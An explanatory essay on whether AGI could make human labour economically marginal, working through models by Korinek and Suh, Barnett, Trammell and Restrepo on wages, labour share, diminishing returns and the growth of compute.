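# Whether advanced AI could make human labour economically marginal, and how to tell how fast it is happening

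## What it would mean for human labour to become economically irrelevant

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, capital (machines, buildings, software) and land. In rich countries, labour is the scarcest of these. A firm can build a factory in a year or two, but a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up and train, and wages have risen for two centuries largely because of that scarcity. Advanced AI might end this scarcity. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do every economically valuable task people do, with robots for the physical ones. If firms could build such machines as easily as they now build factories, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth.

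Human labour would be economically irrelevant if output would barely change when everyone stopped working. People could still have jobs and earn wages in such an economy. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), Anton Korinek distinguishes three functions of work today: it is the bottleneck in production, the main source of most people's income and the main use of their time. Economic irrelevance in this sense would mean only that labour was no longer the bottleneck in production.

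### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Warnings that AI will "replace workers" can mean that fewer people will have jobs, that wages will fall, that workers will receive a smaller share of income, or that wages will be below the cost of living. Any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose national output rises from 100 to 1,000 while total pay rises from 60 to 90. Workers as a group earn 50% more, but the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work rather than to the owners of capital and land, falls from 60% to 9%. The owners' income rises from 40 to 910.

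We can't tell from those figures how many people have jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, write the total wage bill as value added multiplied by the labour share. How a change in the wage bill splits between employment and wages depends on how people respond to pay and how well the labour market works. If 100 people shared the original 60 equally, each earned 0.6. The new total of 90 could mean 100 people earning 0.9 each, or 60 people earning 1.5 each and 40 without work. In the second case, the average wage of those still employed is two and a half times what it was.

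Unemployment can even arise because wages fail to fall. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, describe two routes from technical progress to unemployment. In the first, unemployment is transitional because displaced people need time to find other work. In the second, employers who pay above the going rate to keep staff motivated ("efficiency wages") are reluctant to cut pay when the value of the work drops, so they hire fewer people.

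Whether wages cover the cost of living is a separate test, because it depends on the prices of particular goods. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, thinks that under AGI, computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to other things, while housing, energy and food become more expensive. Suppose a worker earns 0.6 and spends 0.5 on necessities. If pay rises to 0.9 but the relative price of necessities doubles, they now cost 1.0, and the worker can no longer live on wages alone, even though pay has risen by half. The worker would need some other income, however many jobs were available.

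### What sets a wage

In a competitive market, the wage follows the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of work. In a bakery with two ovens, a fifth baker might add 40 loaves a day, and a sixth, who has to queue for an oven, 25. Ignoring the cost of flour, the owner will hire the sixth only if a day's pay is no more than 25 loaves bring in. If pay were much lower, rival bakeries would gain by offering a little more, which would push it up. All six bakers earn about the same, since the owner would lose the same 25 loaves whichever of them left.

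Equipment can raise or lower this wage. A third oven increases how much bread the sixth baker adds, and so raises pay. A machine that does the baker's own job for the price of 10 loaves a day lowers pay, because nobody will pay a person more than 10 loaves for the same work. Unions, minimum wages and dominant employers make actual wages differ from this benchmark, but most models in the debate start from it.

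### Tasks, and what automation does to them

Most technologies help workers in some parts of a business, as an oven helps a baker, and replace them in others, as a robot baker would. For that reason, Acemoglu and Restrepo analyse production by tasks, which are single pieces of work that a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, requires design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, transport and sales. Automation moves a task from people to machines.

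How much that matters to total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input or task replaces another. Below 1 the tasks are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an everyday case of complements: computers invert matrices at great speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. With two tasks, the formula that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use to explain the idea is

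Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done, and σ is the elasticity. Start with 10 units of each task and let a machine raise the first a hundredfold, to 1,000. If σ is 2, output climbs from 40 to about 1,210. If σ is 0.5, output goes from 5 to 9.9, and it could never pass 10 even if the automated task became free and unlimited. The task left to people sets the limit.

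A low labour share, such as the 9% in the earlier example, is a sign of economic irrelevance only if machines can take over the work people do. Where machines can do everything people do, workers simply add to total output, which would fall from 1,000 to 910 if everyone stopped working. But where people do one task that machines cannot do and that all other tasks depend on, output would fall to zero, even though the labour share could also be 9%.

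When machines take over tasks, demand for the people who did them falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect, and one of their examples is the spinning and weaving machinery that displaced artisans and set off the Luddite riots. But machinery also makes cloth cheaper, so more of it sells, and merchants need more people to cart and sell it. That rise in demand for workers in the remaining tasks is the productivity effect. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines, such as the programming and computer-security work that arrived with computers.

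In this framework, automation on its own always lowers the labour share, but it can raise or lower the total demand for workers, depending on how much money it saves. A machine that does £10 of work for £9 displaces the worker as completely as one that does it for £1, but it frees only £1, instead of £9, to spend on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore see "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, as a larger threat to workers than highly productive ones.

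American farming in the nineteenth century shows the effects together. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of income in farming, then about a third of the economy, fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Total demand for labour still rose, because activity moved into industry, which used more labour for each dollar of output, and because new factory and clerical jobs lifted labour's share there from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Displaced farmhands could therefore find other work. If machines could do every task more cheaply than people, including newly invented tasks, neither the productivity effect nor the reinstatement effect would raise demand for human labour.

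### Three ages of scarcity

Labour has not always been the scarce input. Korinek divides economic history and a possible future into three ages, according to what limits output and what the economy can make more of. In his formulas, Y is output, A is technology, T is land, L is labour, K is capital and M is machines that can do what people do.

| Age | Output | What limits output | What the economy can reproduce | What the wage tends towards |
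|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Y = A·F(T, L) | Land | People | Subsistence |
| Industrial | Y = A·F(K, L) | Labour | Capital | A marginal product that rises with technology and capital |
| AGI | Y = A·F(K, L + M) | No fixed input in the simple model | Capital and machines | The return on a machine that does the same work |

The Malthusian age takes its name from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until food runs short. Because land was fixed, each additional person added less to the harvest than the one before, and the population grew until an extra person added only just enough food to keep one person alive. After industrialisation, technology and capital grew much faster than the workforce, and labour became the bottleneck instead of land. Output in the advanced countries has since grown about twentyfold, and wages have risen alongside it.

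The plus sign in the third formula means that a machine can replace a worker one for one, so every machine firms build makes labour, in effect, more abundant and lowers its value. Korinek names land, energy and raw materials as inputs that would stay scarce even then. He treats this age as a possibility, not a forecast. In a 2024 lecture, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, he gave each of three scenarios a chance of more than 10%: "business as usual", with AI giving a boost like that of the internet; AGI within twenty years; and AGI within three to five years.

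The change would be unprecedented in the sense that nothing since industrialisation has stopped labour from being the bottleneck. It would also differ from the pre-industrial Malthusian economy, which could spare the marginal worker but not the workforce as a whole, because land without farmhands produces no harvest. In the third formula, M keeps producing even if L is zero. Malthusian wages also had a floor. When pay fell below subsistence, hunger shrank the workforce until pay recovered. The third formula has no such floor, because the supply of machines does not shrink when people go hungry.

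### Ricardo and Keynes on machinery

The English economist David Ricardo long believed that labour-saving machines benefited every class, because the capital they freed would employ the displaced workers elsewhere. He recanted in a chapter added to the 1821 edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In his example, a capitalist with £20,000 spends £13,000 of it each year on wages. One year, he has half his men build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce food and necessaries worth £7,500. His capital is intact and he still takes his £2,000 profit, but he has only £5,500 left for the next year's wages. Ricardo also imagined a farmer who profits by feeding horses instead of fifty of his hundred men. The economist Wassily Leontief later reversed the image by comparing workers to the horses.

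Ricardo's admirer J. R. McCulloch was dismayed and replied that the only question was whether machines made goods cheaper. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) discusses his "compensation" argument, an early version of the productivity effect, in which lower prices raise demand, production expands, and employers take the displaced workers back. Ricardo conceded that cheap goods benefit buyers, but thought the machine might leave fewer people with the means to buy. In a letter of 30 June 1821, printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour", and only people who could buy or hire a machine would be able to consume anything.

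That letter is closer to the present debate than the £20,000 example, which depends on total output falling when the machine arrives, whereas the economists who now worry about AGI expect output to rise sharply. Ricardo did not think the danger was immediate, because inventions came gradually, the savings they made possible would in time employ more people, and machines could not be built or operated without human labour. AGI with capable robots would remove the last of these reassurances.

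A century later John Maynard Keynes gave the worry its modern name. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises when people find ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and suggested that people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. Keynes expected people to work much less because they would have most of what they needed, and did not argue that their labour would lose its value.

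### The four positions

Economists who take AGI seriously disagree about which of these outcomes to expect. In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's AGI scenarios, wages collapse as machines approach the ability to do every task. Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that people would still earn wages, on average higher than before AGI, while labour's share of income fell towards zero and computing capacity drove all growth. Jones and Tonetti hold that the tasks machines cannot yet do well will limit output, and so keep labour scarce, for decades. Others expect new kinds of work, or a preference for human carers, performers and clergy, to keep people employed alongside very capable machines.

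## The case that full automation would make wages collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the fullest model of how AGI could first raise wages and then lower them. It breaks human work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which it suggests measuring by the number of operations a computer needs to do each task. This measure can differ greatly from how hard people find a task. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking over uneven ground, which people do without thinking, takes a very large number.

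People can do every task, but machines can do only those below an automation frontier. The frontier rises exponentially, in line with the growth of computing power. Chip performance has doubled about every two years since the 1960s, and the computing power behind leading AI systems doubled about every six months in the decade before 2024.

A lot then depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, people never run out of work. But the human brain has finite computing capacity, so there may be a most complex task that people can do, and once the frontier passes it, machines can do everything people can. New kinds of work don't change this in the model, because Korinek and Suh treat new jobs as new combinations of existing tasks. For example, prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, is recent, but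 people could already decide what output they wanted, draft a request, read the answer and judge whether to try again.

### Why wages rise before they fall

The tasks are complements, so output depends on getting all of them done. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, there is one unit of labour and three units of capital, and a unit of either does the same amount of work on any task it can do. Output is then

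Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K is capital and L is labour. The wage comes to (Y(1 − Φ)/L)². Both formulas hold until Φ reaches K/(K + L), or 75% with these numbers. From that point output is simply K + L and the wage is 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output, capital 3 | Wage, capital 3 | Labour share, capital 3 | Wage, capital 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
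| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% | 1.73 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% | 3.24 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 4.00 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 1.00 |

Wages rise at first because capital is plentiful and few tasks can use it. When machines can do only a quarter of the tasks, each of those tasks gets 12 units of capital, while each of the others gets only 1.33 units of labour. Moving some capital to another task sacrifices almost no output, and it lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks, where scarce labour limits output. This is the productivity effect. As automation continues, people crowd into fewer tasks and capital is spread over more. At 50%, each automated task gets 6 units of capital and each remaining task gets 2 units of labour, and the displacement effect exactly offsets the productivity effect. Past 50%, the wage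 falls. At 75%, each task gets 4 units of either capital or labour, so labour is no scarcer than capital and earns no more. Further automation then changes neither output nor wages.

So the wage peaks well before labour stops being scarce. The elasticity affects when the wage peaks but not when labour stops being scarce, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. With 75% of tasks automated, the wage has already collapsed even though labour is still essential. Only people can do the remaining quarter of tasks, and output would fall to zero if they stopped. With all tasks automated, output without workers would fall only from 4 to 3, or from 100 to 99 if capital had grown to 99.

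Wages can also fall late and fast. In another illustration, Korinek and Suh use ten units of capital for each unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.2. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as that share rises from about 83% to about 91%. In this model, decades of rising wages would therefore be no evidence against a later collapse.

### What saving can and cannot do

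With more capital, both turning points come later. In the example, raising capital from 3 to 9 lifts the wage at 75% automation from 1 to 4, because capital is again plentiful compared with the labour available for the remaining tasks. Automation makes labour less scarce and capital accumulation makes it scarcer, so wages depend on which proceeds faster.

Under full automation, accumulating capital can no longer raise wages. Korinek and Suh prove that wages lie between two bounds, however much people save. The lower bound is the wage if nobody ever adds to the capital stock. The upper bound is the wage if capital jumps at once to the most that savers would ever want to hold. As long as people do some tasks, automation keeps raising the upper bound, because extra capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. With unlimited capital, the wage in the example would be 16 at 75% automation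 and 10,000 at 99%. At 100% it would be 1, and the two bounds would meet, because no task would need a person and an additional machine would be equivalent to an additional worker.

If the ranking of tasks has no top, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. Korinek and Suh model the case where the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate each year. If that rate exceeds the fastest growth in capital that the economy can sustain, which is 18% a year with the values they use in their simulations, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there. If the fraction shrinks more slowly, wages rise forever, and they rise fastest when it shrinks by 9% a year.

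### Four simulated paths

The simulations start from an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. They differ only in how machines take over the remaining tasks.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The fraction left to people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in step with output |
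| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Grows 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows as capital catches up | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

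In the two AGI scenarios, the wage drops from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds, while output grows about nine times as fast as in business as usual. The AGI dates are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. The simulations can show how the collapse would unfold if Hinton is right, but they don't test his estimate.

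In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages collapse only temporarily. They fall because machines take over many tasks before there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. Once capital catches up, the long tail of tasks still done by humans is enough to restore wage growth. In year five, nobody could tell from wages alone whether this or the aggressive AGI scenario was under way.

Slowing automation could prevent the collapse, but it would reduce output. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would let automation proceed freely for 14 years and then slow it, for example by reserving some jobs for people. Wages would keep growing exponentially. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually amount to almost everything the economy could have produced.

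Who loses, and when, depends on how workers' abilities differ and how quickly firms can add compute. If workers differ in the most complex task they can do, AI catches up with them one group after another. Workers it has caught up with earn what a machine doing the same work earns, while a shrinking group who can do more complex tasks earns more and more. Average pay could therefore rise while most people's pay falls. Firms also need time to turn existing factories into data centres. When AI first becomes able to do a task, there may be too little compute to run it widely, so people go on doing the work. Wages fall as firms add compute, and start rising again once machines have taken over those tasks completely and people have moved to others. In the meantime, owners of compute earn very high returns.

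### When some resources are fixed

Korinek and Suh then add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it 10% of income. Wages now peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario, where there are always some tasks that only people can do.

With a fixed amount of land, each additional machine adds less than the one before, until building more is no longer worthwhile. Automation continues, so it always outpaces the accumulation of machines eventually. The wage then falls to the return on a machine, which itself falls until it just covers wear and tear and the reward people require for saving. With the values used in the simulations, the wage falls to 0.14, compared with 0.5 in the AGI scenarios without a fixed resource.

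### Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence

That result does not guarantee that a person could live on the wage. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) argues that people plausibly could not. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of labour and starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where A is technology, K is capital and L counts human and AI workers together. The wage is then a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too.

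In the short run, physical capital could be the scarce input. AI workers are software, so their number can grow as fast as firms can make chips. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take extensive planning and slow permitting. If a is two-thirds and b is one-third, and AI multiplies the workforce by 1,000 while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by 90%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage returns to its original level. Barnett himself calls the short-run version potentially misleading, because AI workers would also build infrastructure and do research.

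Barnett's long-run argument rests on limits to innovation and to land and energy, which investment can't expand indefinitely. Productivity growth of only 1% a year, continued for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He thinks innovation must therefore slow at some point, and that adding AI workers would then leave less land and energy for each worker. In a Malthusian economy, the cost of feeding a worker sets a floor under wages. With AI workers, the floor would be the cost of running one, which could be far lower. Demand for land to run computers could also make food more expensive as wages fell. Comparative advantage might still give people work, but it does not guarantee that they would earn enough to buy food.

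Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses, not results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people. They cover only wages. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare and expects that people could live well on investments, government support or charity.

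### How much depends on diminishing returns

Many people reach Barnett's conclusion by a shorter argument, that nobody will pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, points out that this argument leaves out a premise. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's valuable work, electricity may become expensive, and wages need not fall. Robots that do what people do are like immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. Once investors have built the extra capital that a larger workforce needs, wages should return to their earlier level.

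Robots lower wages in this simple setting only if doubling both workers and capital less than doubles output (diminishing returns) and robots are very close substitutes for people. In a comment on the post, Barnett agreed that these are almost exactly his conditions. Trammell takes no position on how likely they are.

Fixed resources are the most obvious source of diminishing returns, but their effect is currently weak. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that less than 5% of income goes to owners of natural resources and that this share is not noticeably rising. If it stayed at 5%, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital would lower wages by only 29%, and a 41% rise in productivity would undo the loss. On these assumptions, a wage crash caused by land scarcity within 20 years seems unlikely. But if other inputs are poor substitutes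 for land and energy, the share of income going to owners of those resources would grow as machines multiplied, eventually approaching 100%.

Korinek and Suh's basic model has no diminishing returns of this kind, but wages still collapse. Workers start out earning more than machines because they are scarce, and full automation removes that premium. How far wages fall depends on what a machine earns, and the model assumes that one unit of capital can do the work of one unit of labour on every automated task. In a footnote to his post, Trammell disputes Korinek and Suh's calculation that wages would settle at a low level. He argues that an equally reasonable way of extending today's economy to full automation could give almost any answer, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for their method.

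Capital that goes into robots is not available for the tools and buildings that make people more productive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, cheap robots draw away so much of this investment that wages can fall even without diminishing returns. If tools and buildings account for a third of income, a tenfold drop in the price of robots lowers wages by 54%, unless general productivity more than doubles. In the same model, wages can rise if robots stay expensive.

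### How far investment and innovation could offset the fall

Before full automation, AI's effect on wages depends heavily on how quickly investment responds. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by The Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the years to 2030, assuming that AI takes over only cognitive work. In their middle scenario, average wages in 2030 are 5.5% higher than without AI if capital can expand freely at its usual return, but only 1.9% higher with the slower response they consider realistic. Average wages rise even in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, although pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI. Average wages would fall only if investment responded much more weakly.

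Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed that new technology cannot lower the average wage if capital expands until its return is back to normal. This is reassuring about partial automation, but full automation can break that condition. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the return on capital rises from about 0.16 to 0.5 and stays there however much people save, because capital no longer needs workers to be productive.

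Faster innovation could support wages for longer. When Korinek and Suh assume that AI automates research as well as production, wages still fall to the level of a machine's earnings, but those earnings then rise with technology, and wage growth accelerates along with output growth. Barnett also thinks innovation could keep wages stable or rising for many years after AGI arrives, because the physical limits are still far off. His estimate of 1 in 3 for the next 20 years already includes this possibility.

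The timing of this help is less clear. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to build up. They think this is probably a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually limit both production and research, but they do not model the two forces together.

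The collapse also requires machines to replace people perfectly. In an economy with one unit of labour and 99 of capital, the wage is 1 if the two are perfect substitutes and equally productive. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, machines can still produce everything alone, but people add something slightly different. The wage is then about 11, even though labour receives only 9% of income. Restrepo proves that total wages need not fall even when machines can do all the work.

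## The case that people keep their wages but stop mattering to growth

Work that a machine can do still has value if the machine could be doing something else useful. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, builds his model of an economy with AGI on this point. People in the model therefore keep earning wages even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

He assumes that developers eventually learn to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute (the computing capacity available to run AI), and that total compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he also counts the energy the machines use as compute.

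Restrepo treats the human touch similarly. Many people would rather see a human therapist, but he asks whether they would insist on one if a machine matched the best therapists, knew its patients perfectly and never got tired. If enough compute can make up for any shortfall, a preference for human workers only means that replacing them takes a lot of compute.

In *Discussion* (2025), their formal response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian doubt that this works for sport, where much of the value lies in human struggle and achievement. But they don't think the exception restores labour's role in growth. Output can keep rising as long as machines do enough tasks, so growth would not depend on athletes even though they would keep their jobs.

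### Which work machines take over

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of an extra unit of it. He calls a task supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics. He offers these only as illustrations, since which tasks are bottlenecks depends on what people in the future want.

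This is a broader meaning of "bottleneck" than usual. In the earlier example of two tasks with an elasticity of 2, machines raise one task from 10 units to 1,000 while people keep doing 10 units of the other. The human task meets Restrepo's definition because an extra unit of it now adds 11 units of output instead of 2, and that value will keep rising. Most people would not call it a bottleneck, though, because output can keep growing forever as machines do more of theirs.

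As long as only people do a bottleneck task, the number of people limits how much of it gets done. Everything else expands with compute, so an extra unit of the task becomes increasingly valuable. The compute that could do the task is finite and does not become more valuable in the same way. It eventually becomes worthwhile to move compute into the task, though people may keep doing it alongside the machines.

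Restrepo argues that comparative advantage wouldn't necessarily reserve any bottlenecks for people. The theory implies that if people and machines trade, each should specialise in what they do relatively best, but he says full specialisation makes sense only when the two sides are of similar size. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the small country specialises, but the large one has to produce both goods because its partner can't supply enough of either.

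Supplementary work can stay human because automating it may never be the best use of compute. Suppose audiences will pay £30,000 for another year of a musician's performances, while the compute that could replace the musician would earn £50,000 elsewhere. Nobody will use that compute to replace the musician. If demand pushed the musician's pay above £50,000, automating the work would become profitable, which would bring pay back down. These jobs could therefore last indefinitely, but their wages would still be limited by what the compute could earn elsewhere.

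### From a product to a sum

A small example shows where that limit comes from. Output is the square root of the product of task 1 and task 2, so both tasks are bottlenecks. One unit of compute does one unit of task 1. At first only people can do task 2, and there is one worker. If Q is compute and L is labour, output is √(Q × L), so more compute makes the worker more productive.

Now suppose AGI arrives, and 100 units of compute can do what the worker does. Once there are at least 100 units, the best division of compute between the tasks gives an output of (Q + 100L)/20. Labour and compute are now added together, so the worker adds as much to output as 100 more units of compute would.

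| Compute | Output without AGI | Wage without AGI | Output with AGI | Wage with AGI | Labour share with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 400 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 505 | 5 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50,005 | 5 | 0.01% |

With AGI, the wage stays at 5 because the worker saves 100 units of compute, each of which would add 0.05 to output elsewhere, and no employer would pay more than that. With 10,000 units of compute, output would fall only from 505 to 500 if the worker stopped. Without AGI, wages keep pace with output, labour always receives half of it, and output would fall to zero if the worker stopped.

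Restrepo proves that the same thing happens with any number of tasks, as long as doubling all the inputs doubles output. In the long run,

Y = A × (Q + C)

where A is what one unit of compute adds to output, and C is the compute it would take to replace everyone. Each person counts according to the most compute-intensive work they can do, because that is where they save the most. Supplementary work that stays human adds a further term, which is always smaller than the cost of replacing the people who do it. Since C is fixed and Q keeps growing, labour's share goes to zero.

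The limit on wages can rise if technology improves. Restrepo extends the model to scientific research, which today depends on the number of researchers and so, eventually, on population. With AGI, research grows with compute instead. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year, and each doubling in the level of technology makes further percentage gains four times as hard. Technology then improves by 5% a year and output grows by 15%. The formula implies that wages also rise by 5% a year, because each unit of compute that a worker saves now produces more. Labour's share of output still shrinks by almost a tenth every year.

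### Why total wages do not fall

To prove that workers as a group do not lose from AGI, Restrepo imagines sending 1% of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, to a "no-AGI zone" where they produce everything as people did before AGI. Because output is proportional to inputs, they produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to produce. The rest of the economy loses what those workers were adding to it, which in a competitive market is 1% of total wages with AGI.

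A competitive economy already arranges its workers and machines to produce as much as possible, so this move cannot raise output. The economy must therefore lose at least as much as the zone produces, and total wages today must be at least as high as before AGI, even if nobody actually moves.

In the example, a worker with no computers would split the day between the two tasks and produce 0.5. With AGI, the wage is 5. Better software would lower that wage because the worker would save less compute. If software cut the compute needed to replace the worker from 100 units to 25, the wage would be 2.5. If it cut the compute needed to one unit, the wage would be 0.5, the same as the worker could have earned without computers, and further improvements would not lower it.

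This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because "before AGI" here means an economy with no compute, and today's workers already benefit from a great deal of it. In the table, the wage drops from 10 to 5 if AGI arrives when there are 400 units of compute, and from 50 to 5 if it arrives at 10,000 units. Thompson and colleagues raise the same objection and consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. In Restrepo's own analysis of the transition, wages can also fall when compute is plentiful and machines take over each task as soon as software can do it.

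The result is therefore compatible with the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe. In the earlier example with three units of capital per worker, Restrepo's proof rules out a wage below the starting level of 1, but it allows the wage to fall back to 1 from its peak of 2.25.

### What happens if land is scarce

The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a no-AGI zone would need land, energy and materials, and if the AGI economy had already bought these up, they could not produce what they used to. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise this objection to the paper in a podcast episode (*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*). Benzell adds that robots could draw investment away from the equipment that makes people productive, as in Trammell and Korinek's example. He still thought there was about a 70%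 chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI.

Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when other resources are scarce, but gives two reasons to think the damage would be limited. AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the proof would still apply to workers and natural resources taken together, so the sum of wages and rents could not fall. That income would still go to people, who own the land as well as their labour.

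The second reply offers little reassurance to people who own no land. Suppose an economy without compute produces 100, of which 70 goes to wages and 30 to landowners. After AGI, wages could be 10 and rents 110. The total has risen to 120, as Restrepo says it must, but a tenant who lives on wages has lost six-sevenths of their income and probably pays more rent. This version of the result is consistent with Barnett's argument that scarce land could push wages below subsistence.

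Thompson and colleagues doubt more generally that output would stay proportional to compute and labour. Rare minerals could limit growth no matter what machines can do. Restrepo's output formula also includes people's tastes, and there is good evidence that people spend a larger share of their income on services such as healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. How that would affect workers depends on whether people or machines supply those services.

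### How much compute it would take

Restrepo gives the capacity of one human brain as 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. For 8 billion people, that makes 8×10²⁵ to 8×10²⁷. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹, which would have to double roughly 16 to 23 times to match all human brains. He also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, at which point human brains would make up less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. (Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined. It is Restrepo's upper figure for one.)

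The figure for computers is already out of date. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a popular AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100's speed on paper as almost 2×10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so the total is about 4×10²². That leaves 11 to 18 doublings. Part of the difference may come from counting operations on 8-bit numbers, since chips typically do about half as many on 16-bit numbers. Data centres had also not yet installed all of the chips.

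Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, it would match the capacity of all human brains between about 2032 and 2036. If machines could also do every bottleneck task, labour's share of income could then be at most half. Seven more doublings of chip capacity, which would take about four years, would lower that limit to below 1%. Benzell gives less than a 10% chance that labour's share will fall below 1% within a century of AGI, partly because he expects some services to require a person.

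Compute probably can't keep growing that fast for so long. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, while chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. If compute kept tripling, annual spending would have to reach roughly 140 times its 2026 level before machines matched even the lower estimate for human brains. That is more than the world economy produces today. Compute could keep tripling for that long only if AI made the economy grow much faster or chips improved much more quickly. If compute doubled every two years instead, matching human brains would take 22 to 36 years.

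Thompson and colleagues think compute might stop growing, which would undermine one of Restrepo's two assumptions. Annual improvements in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% in the years around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018, and chip components are approaching the size of atoms. Without gains in efficiency, twice the compute costs twice as much, and firms will stop adding it once people are cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would still be cheaper decades from now for some visual tasks that computers can already do. If compute levelled off, labour's share would too. But growth in compute has not slowed so far. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, mainly because firms spent more.

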